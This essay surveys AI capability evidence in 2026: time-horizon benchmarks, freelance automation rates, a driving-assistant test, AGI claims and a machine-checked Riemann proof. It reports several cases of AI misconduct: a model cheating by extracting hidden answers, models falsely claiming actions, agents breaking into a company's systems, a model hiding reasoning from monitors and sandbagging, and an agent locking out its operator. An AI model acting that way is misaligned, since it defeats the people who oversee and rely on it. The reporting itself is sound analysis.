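These rates illustrate the method and are not measurements. The curve slopes gently, so a model with a horizon of nearly five hours should complete more than a quarter of 16-hour tasks but fail about one in 80 tasks that take a person a minute.

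METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a "time horizon" measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate also varies between tasks of similar length, so a 50 per cent time horizon does not mean it has an even chance on each one. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

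### From two seconds to twelve hours

In the table, GPT-2's horizon comes from Kwa and colleagues. The next four horizons are as rounded by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last three come from Metavert.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
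| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger suite of 228 tasks and reported doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At the slowest of these rates, the horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year, and at the fastest it grows 17-fold.

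The starting date explains much of the gap, because recent growth has been faster. The choice of tasks also matters. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent. It raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320 minutes, so the trend became steeper. METR had no strict rule for selecting tasks, and it thinks the new ones probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old. In March, METR (2026) described a statistical correction that had since cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

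In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that a success rate of 50 per cent tells us nothing about reliability. He notes that horizons are much lower at 80 per cent and that there are no data at 95 or 99. The table partly supports him. From GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon doubled in two months, but the 80 per cent horizon rose by only four minutes. Over longer periods, however, the two have grown at similar rates. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 and 204 days, so reliable performance has improved too, from a lower level.

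The way agents failed also changed. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found that GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 cases, while o1 had done so in only 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too early in half of its cases. The two samples are not directly comparable, because o1's failures came from harder tasks than GPT-4's.

### How firm are the figures?

The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would affect all models alike, so it would mostly shift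 the trend line up or down without changing its slope.

The human times have two faults, one that understates the models' horizons and one that overstates them. On the longer tasks in the original suite, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, and METR averages only the successes. Accounting for the failures raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, according to ErnestScribbler. The testers also did not know the projects they were working on. In a test by Kwa and colleagues on some of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A job that takes a maintainer half an hour might therefore count as two and a half to nine hours of work. METR recommends comparing an agent with a new employee or an outside contractor.

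Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimate the relationship between the two from the data instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute the exponential trend, but their result means that equal distances on METR's chart do not represent equal gains in ability.

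The measurements are least certain for the best models. METR's January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the others would take. The best models also complete so many of the long tasks that few are left to show where they start to fail. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a margin of error that runs from about 5 to 61 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

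A month later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. The margin is so wide because the exclusion removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

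### Work that a client would accept

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects from the freelance market. They bought past work from freelancers on Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere, covering fields including product design, architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each project contains the client's brief, the files that came with it and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

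An agent receives the brief and the files and must produce the finished work. Three people then compare it with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, completed six of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5 per cent. The two agents in second place each completed five, so the ranking means little. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 per cent of the deliverables, missing parts in 36 per cent and corrupted or unusable files in 18 per cent. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house looked different from one view to the next. Poor drawing is a lack of skill, but most adults would check that a file opens and that a video is roughly the right length before sending it to a client.

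Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time. Because nearly everything failed, agreement would be high even by chance. Two people who each accepted 2.5 per cent of the work at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time. The researchers also audited every deliverable that the evaluators had marked as a success.

Scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the top result to July 2026. Clark and The Decoder both put it at 16.1 per cent, which differs from the paper's figure by less than one project.

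The set-up had also improved, so better models do not explain all of the gain. Agents could now use more than 30 professional programs and work for up to 24 hours on each project. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes, which addressed the agents' failure to check their work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual limit and not far below the median price of a human freelancer.

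### Why the two tests disagree

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 4.2 per cent of the freelance projects. Its horizon of 12 hours is close to the projects' median length, so it should have completed roughly half of them if they were like METR's tasks.

The tests cover different kinds of work. METR needs tasks that software can mark, which favours programming. Mazeika and colleagues needed work that people could inspect in a web browser, so they left out back-end programming, where agents might have done well. Much of the remaining work depends on vision, hearing and the use of graphical programs.

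They also apply different standards. A program either passes or fails METR's automatic check, whereas a client may reject work for reasons that aren't in the brief. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. The Center for AI Safety found a similar gap when it tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.3 per cent that people had passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge could notice only by opening the model.

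Training may widen the gap. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has mainly improved coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, which it presented in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America, progress on some abilities remained exponential, but models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

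The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates on the freelance projects stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. Agents could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they finished in minutes some programming jobs that would take a person hours. A time horizon cannot describe these results because there is no project length at which success starts to fall.

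The human standard comes from hundreds of specialists, so a low automation rate doesn't show that agents are less capable than an ordinary person. Few people could model a ring, animate an advertisement and draw up a floor plan to a professional standard. METR's chart is better evidence that agents are becoming more independent in software work, while the Remote Labor Index better tests how many kinds of work they can do.

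Neither METR's tasks nor the freelance projects cover a whole job. METR acknowledges, as Witkin stresses in *Against the METR graph*, that its tasks involve no other agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource and rarely penalize mistakes. The freelance projects exclude teamwork and conversation with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores on such self-contained tasks would not imply that AI could take over entire professions. Witkin goes further, claiming that METR's results provide almost no evidence about AI replacing workers. That seems too strong, because Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones.

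### When a request cannot be met

An agent working alone also has to recognise when it should not finish a task. *CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests this with a simulated voice assistant for drivers. The agent has 58 tools, including ones for finding routes and opening windows, and must obey 19 rules. Another language model plays the driver.

The test has 100 ordinary tasks and 90 that Kirmayr and colleagues made impossible by removing something the agent needs. If the driver asks for the fastest route to Paris and the route-finding tool is missing, the agent should say that it cannot look up routes. Another 50 tasks are ambiguous. The agent must first look for the missing detail itself, perhaps in the driver's stored preferences, and ask the driver only if it cannot find it. An agent that refused everything would do well on the impossible tasks but fail the ordinary ones.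 SaliTrap had no such safeguard for its impossible requests.

The table shows how often models with reasoning switched on, and GPT-4.1 without it, succeeded on all three attempts at a task.

| Model | Ordinary | Impossible | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 48% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 52% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 66% | 60% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61% | 57% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 31% | 22% |

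The best model on ordinary tasks was not the best at admitting its limits. Kirmayr and colleagues examined failures by two of the models and found that GPT-4.1 often claimed to have done something it had no means of doing. GPT-5 more often failed to mention a step it had been unable to take, such as the weather check that the rules require before it opens the sunroof. On the ambiguous tasks, about 90 per cent of GPT-5's failures came from acting or asking the driver before it had gathered the available information. Kirmayr and colleagues think training rewards a plausible completion more than an open admission of failure. Anthropic similarly blamed training for its shopkeeper's discounts.

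The simulated driver also made mistakes, which lowered GPT-5's rate of succeeding five times in a row on the impossible tasks by about nine percentage points. The results don't cover models from after early 2026.

One remedy is to take the final decision away from the model. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), an entry for a CAR-bench competition, has the model propose each action and ordinary code check it against the rules before it is carried out. The code can enforce the weather check every time, but only if someone has turned the rule into a test that a program can run. Kirmayr and colleagues did this for 12 of their 19 rules and needed a language model to judge the other seven.

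Outside a simulation, it also matters what an agent is allowed to do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing entered a real company's computer systems without permission. The incident showed that the agents could act on their own for a long time but judged poorly what their task permitted.

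## The claim of September 2026 that general intelligence has arrived

Less than two months after that break-in, on 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people looking back in a few years would date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Asked directly whether OpenAI had reached AGI, he said that in his personal view it had, according to ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that he left readers to decide for themselves. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes an account of the same briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

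Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and that another 400,000 of the company's chips would come online next. Brockman replied that the AGI era was now beginning, whether people dated it from Astra, its predecessor or its successor. ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026) reproduces both posts. If any of the three models could mark the start, no particular result of Astra's can decide whether AGI has arrived.

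Both men had something to sell, which is a reason to ask for evidence but not to think the claim false. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Gary Marcus made much the same complaint, according to UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI*.

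### What would count

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Constantin cites a looser definition that the company also uses, systems that are generally smarter than humans. The charter's definition is harder to meet because it requires autonomy and covers most paid work.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says general intelligence requires all the cognitive abilities people have. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) turns a similar idea into a score, using the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as the standard. It assigns up to 10 points to each of ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5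 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for storing long-term memories. A system with full marks in the other nine abilities would score 90 per cent, even if it could not retain anything it learned from one day to the next.

Yann LeCun rejects the term "general intelligence". He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only because we can't imagine most of the problems we are bad at. Hassabis replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. In Hassabis's view, a general learner still has to specialise in practice because its time and memory are limited.

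Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google takes nearly the opposite position. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how good it is. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models general but not very good. He and Peter Norvig therefore declared in 2023 that AGI was already here.

| Definition | Requirement | Verdict on current systems |
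|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Autonomy, and better than people at most economically valuable work | Not shown; the best agent completed about 16% of freelance projects in July 2026 |
| Hassabis | All human cognitive abilities | Not yet, chiefly for lack of lasting learning and consistency |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The ability profile of a well-educated adult | No for GPT-5, at 57% |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | An open-ended range of tasks, at any level of skill | Yes, since about 2023 |
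| LeCun | None, as he rejects the term | The question is badly posed; language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence |

The yes in the fourth row is correct but gives Brockman little support. If GPT-4 was already general in this sense, general intelligence did not arrive with Astra's launch. The definition also leaves out independence, so a system could meet it without being a general agent.

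The AGI Society looked for Astra's results on tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It found no generally accepted test. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a system must create something its designers cannot explain, it lists evidence from earlier GPT models instead of Astra. OpenAI's own figures for Astra are uneven, including 97.6 per cent on a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which consists of tasks on a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The Society treats such results as evidence about several components of general intelligence and notes that nobody has tested Astra directly on other components. This seems a fair reading, and it supports neither Huang's announcement nor a flat denial.

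### Problems on paper

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher at New York University, argues that progress is real because models now beat most people at most problems that can be solved on paper. Chen, Belkin and colleagues went further in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, months before Astra, arguing that AI already has general intelligence by reasonable standards. They reason that we credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without examining how their minds work. Since no person is good at everything or free of mistakes, they consider it unfair to demand either of a machine, or to insist that it think as we do.

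This refutes the objection that one silly answer shows a lack of general intelligence. Wilson's claim also seems right about text. Among the everyday exams with human scores, the best models have matched or passed ordinary people on the two that rely least on video.

But we can judge a person by an exam partly because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who solves hard physics problems can almost certainly also notice that a delivery has not arrived, so an examiner needn't check. We do have to check a model, because it sometimes has one ability without the other. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, solved most of the first ARC puzzles but almost none of the ARC games. In an exam, somebody has also already identified the problem and stated it with the relevant facts, whereas the car wash question leaves that work to the reader.

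Chen and colleagues could answer that this only makes the machine's profile different from ours, and that they never claimed the two were the same. That is a good answer to whether the word "intelligent" applies, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to let a system run a shop unsupervised.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser in September that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Two months later, it was harder to make these criticisms of AI in general.

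The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for a number s with real part above 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the function to other complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of one-half. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes below a given value differs from the standard estimate. If Riemann was right, that difference is as small as it can be.

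On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with an internal version of Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The next day two independent groups said they had "full confidence" in it, as Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports.

No person had read the whole proof, so confidence in it depends on how it was checked. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes two stages. Two tools first confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the same as the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean. A correct proof of a slightly different statement would not prove the hypothesis. Separate programs then checked the proof itself. Lean's kernel, the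 small part of Lean that does this, tests every step against basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that programmers have written kernels in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Anthropic has since cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to the newsletter thezvi.

The result is strong evidence against the view that these systems only recombine answers they have seen, because there was no published proof to copy. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had privately shown mathematicians his own 900-page draft, written without AI, which others are still examining. The result also came remarkably quickly. In August Anthropic had reported that Claude could not settle the hypothesis, although it improved a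 related result. In October Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, thought nobody could expect a solution before 2050.

There are reasons to be cautious about what this work implies for general agents. Alpöge chose a promising approach and directed the project, although he says Claude often outpaced him and made advances beyond his own command of the subject. Nobody has published a measurement of how much each contributed to the collaboration. Mathematics also provides feedback that most work lacks, because Lean can immediately reject a bad step without human help. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding, which nothing can check in that way.

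The last reason is that the system was not Astra. OpenAI announced in September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, but that system was not Astra either. Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reports that an internal model took 88 hours. The AGI Society notes that this model was more capable than Astra, which OpenAI used afterwards to formalise and verify the result. Combining the achievements of several systems does not show what any one of them can do. By early December the fluid proof had also won less confidence than Alpöge's, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, so it adds little to the argument for now.

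Tao was unimpressed for a different reason. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him as saying "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from the proof. Mathematicians prize such problems for the ideas that solve them. But his complaint is about the result's value to people, and it doesn't make the proof less valid, even if nobody understands it yet.

### The record of repairs

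Defenders of progress also point to how often critics have had to withdraw claims about what AI cannot do. According to Mint, the mathematician Alain Connes said in 2000 that the problems on a list including the Riemann hypothesis were "totally inaccessible to computers". AI has also overcome later examples of its limits, including GPT-3's mistake of treating cranberry juice as fatal, the Winograd schemas and most of the trick questions of early 2026. Defenders therefore see little reason to expect the current failures to last.

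This argument from past cases has some force, but less than it appears to. Once the mistakes on one list are repaired, critics make another, so there will always be both new lists and new repairs. Neither alone shows whether mistakes are becoming rarer. Some repairs are also narrow, as KataGo's were.

If critics had to search harder for each new failure, that would show general improvement, and there is some sign of this. Google DeepMind selected the questions in Humanity's First Exam because models from early to mid-2026 had trouble with them, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released soon afterwards, answered nearly all of them correctly. Most of the questions were private, so direct training on them is unlikely to explain the result. However, thezvi, a regular user, judged that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor but had taken steps back "on many forms of usefulness".

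### A theorem about world models

A *world model* is an internal representation that predicts what will follow from an action. Marcus and LeCun say that general agents need one and that language models lack an adequate one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the claim that general agents need one.

Their theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in, the rules never change, every state can be reached from every other, and there are at least two actions. A goal may be a sequence of smaller goals, and its *depth* n is the length of the sequence. The agent must do nearly as well as possible on every goal up to that depth:

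Pr(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest achievable probability

Here δ is the agent's permitted failure rate. The theorem is that anyone who watches such an agent choose among goals can work out the rules of its environment from those choices alone.

Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability P, which only the agent has had a chance to learn. An observer sets it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. Over n presses, the door must open at most k times, or it must open more than k times, and the agent has to commit to one of these with its first move. If k is very low, a competent agent commits to "more than k". If k is very high, it commits to "at most k". It changes over when k is near nP, so k/n at that point is an estimate of P. By repeating this for every state and action, the observer recovers the whole set of rules. If P̂ is the estimate, its error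 is limited by

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth n of 101, and at most 0.007 at a depth of 10,001. An agent that succeeds at longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model. Richens and colleagues proved that no such guarantee exists for agents that only have to manage one step.

The theorem applies only to agents that satisfy its condition, and nobody has shown that a language model does, so we can't use it to infer a model of the world from the many things Astra does well. The condition is hard to satisfy mainly because it covers every achievable goal. The failure rate matters less, since raising δ from 0.1 to 0.5 in the example increases the maximum error only from 0.07 to 0.09. But if the agent always fails at even one achievable goal, δ is 1 and the formula gives no limit on the error. GPT-5 failed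 at some of METR's tasks every time.

The ARC games are closer to the theorem's environment than a shop is. A shop has no finite list of states, its owner can't observe what customers intend, and a discount code given away on Monday changes what they ask for on Tuesday. But even in the games, the designers tested Astra on one goal per level, not on everything it might have tried to do.

The theorem is more useful as an argument against the view that an agent could become widely competent through habits alone. If language-model agents become reliable across long and varied goals in an environment of this kind, they will have a world model, whether or not anyone designed one. The theorem does not establish whether training mostly on text can produce such a model.

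### LeCun's dishwasher

LeCun thinks that it can't, and his main reason is a comparison of data. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

through the eyes. A large language model trains on perhaps 3 × 10¹³ tokens of about three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The two are about equal, although a person reading for eight hours a day would need something like half a million years to get through the text. LeCun concludes that text is too thin a source, and that machines must learn from continuous data such as video. Brockman disagrees. He told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, in April 2026 that the debate about how far text models could go was over, and that they would go all the way to AGI.

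A count of bytes is a poor measure of what there is to learn, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical and most of the child's data is repetition. LeCun replies that this repetition makes learning possible, since a learner can predict the next moment only if that moment depends on the last. The reply is reasonable, but it no longer relies on the totals as evidence. People blind from birth also acquire common sense, which suggests that no particular quantity of visual data is essential. But they handle objects and move about, so their case supports LeCun's broader point about physical experience. Leading models now train on pictures too, and their scores on Humanity's Sixth Sense suggest that this has not yet been enough.

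His other argument is that a ten-year-old can clear a table and load a dishwasher without any training, and no robot can. The evidence from 2025 mostly supports him. In April, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it made frequent mistakes. In October, the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid household robot priced at $20,000. 1X planned to have an employee control Neo remotely for chores it could not do by itself. Robots that learn from training data are a young technology, and developers may have improved them considerably since then.

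Remote control offers a way to tell whether Neo fails at a chore because of its intelligence or its body, since a person takes over from the robot's software. If a person can do the chore through Neo and the software cannot, the body is not what prevents it. But the body matters too. When Joanna Stern tried Neo for the Wall Street Journal, it took about five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher, even with a person controlling it.

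The best reply to LeCun is that the chore may be the wrong test. A paralysed person can't load a dishwasher either, and nobody doubts her general intelligence. Hassabis asks for cognitive abilities, which need not include dexterity. This reply excuses a lack of finger control, but not a failure to know that a wet plate will slip or that the knives should point downwards. A model could show that it knows such things by giving a person instructions. The AGI Society's list includes the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. A version in which the model instructs a person who does exactly as told would come closer to testing this knowledge separately from dexterity.

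### Marcus on reliability

Marcus bases his case on the difference between stating a rule and following it. In 2025 he pointed out that language models could recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves. He argued that a program with a proper model of the board would not do this, because it would keep track of where the pieces are. He expects the same weakness to make agents unreliable wherever they have to keep track of changing facts.

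Some experimental evidence points the other way. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without ever showing it a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match. Learning to predict sequences can therefore produce a model of what the sequences describe. But Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, and the network was trained on a vast number of games, so the experiment does not show that Astra keeps an accurate account of an office.

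Reliability has improved too. After the July break-in, OpenAI devised tests of how models behave when a task is difficult or impossible. ynet reports that, without the released product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its assigned target in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. This is the strongest answer to Marcus, although it comes from the developer's own tests. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than earlier models at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes underperform on purpose without the monitors detecting it. Astra's good results are weaker evidence of reliability if it can tell when it is being tested.

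A later incident shows the problem in ordinary work. thezvi quotes Sy Campos, whose company ran a group of cooperating agents. When a co-founder asked about an old security flaw, a content filter stopped the lead agent from working. Another agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, then took over the group, froze the lead agent and locked the co-founder out of his main means of controlling it. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, and the agent may have been trying to restore the service. But an employee who found the manager unresponsive would not normally lock out the owner.

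### Learning on the job

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so a model in use does not improve as a new employee does over a few months of having mistakes explained. According to ynet, Astra's training data ends on 30 April 2026. Anything a user wants it to know about later events, or about a particular firm, has to be in its input.

Astra's input can hold about 1.05 million tokens, or very roughly 790,000 words. If an office worker reads and writes 10,000 words a day, the model could keep an exact record of about 79 days of that work, nearly four working months, before the harness had to summarise or discard anything. That may be enough for many jobs. In the ARC games, Astra did much better with an adapter that kept its earlier work available.

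The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that a record is not the same as a skill. He gave the example of a saxophone teacher who lets each student try once, sends her away at the first wrong note, and writes down what went wrong for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. However good the instructions became, nobody would learn to play. The comparison exaggerates, because office work depends less on physical skill and more on things that can be written down. Still, much of what an experienced colleague knows, such as which client means it when he says a matter is urgent, never gets into a manual.

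OpenAI staff had written guides to show their models how to do things inside the company. According to 卜, in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛*, Brockman said some of these guides made Astra perform worse, because it found better methods than the ones they prescribed. He takes this as a sign of how well the model generalises, and he may be right. It also means that one of the main ways to teach a finished model about a workplace had stopped helping in those cases.

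Developers could retrain a model on its own experience, as DeepMind did with SIMA 2. But it is difficult to do this for each workplace without damaging the model's existing abilities or causing it to reveal one customer's secrets to another. These look like engineering problems rather than proofs of impossibility, but until somebody solves them, Hendrycks and colleagues have good reason to treat memory storage as a separate requirement.

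### A bet that ends in 2027

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, have a bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage bet that it would, and Marcus bet that it would not. The AGI Society reports that Marcus cited these tasks in his response to Huang, and that both men regard eight successes as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

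Two of the tasks are to follow a new film and a new novel well enough to answer questions about the characters and their motives. Others are to learn almost any new video game within hours, write accurate biographies and legal briefs without inventing anything, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description, and turn mathematical proofs in English into a form a computer can check. The last three are to write Pulitzer-worthy books, write Oscar-worthy screenplays, and make Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries.

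Brundage's chances have improved in 2026. Astra's success at the ARC games and its work on formalising the Navier–Stokes proof bear directly on two of the tasks, and judges might accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as equal to a Nobel discovery. Marcus looks safest on the literary tasks. In late November thezvi still described AI systems as "remarkably bad" at writing. If AI systems fail at both the books and the screenplays, Brundage can win only if they succeed at all eight other tasks, including the biographies, the legal briefs and the bug-free code, where a single fabrication or error can count as failure.
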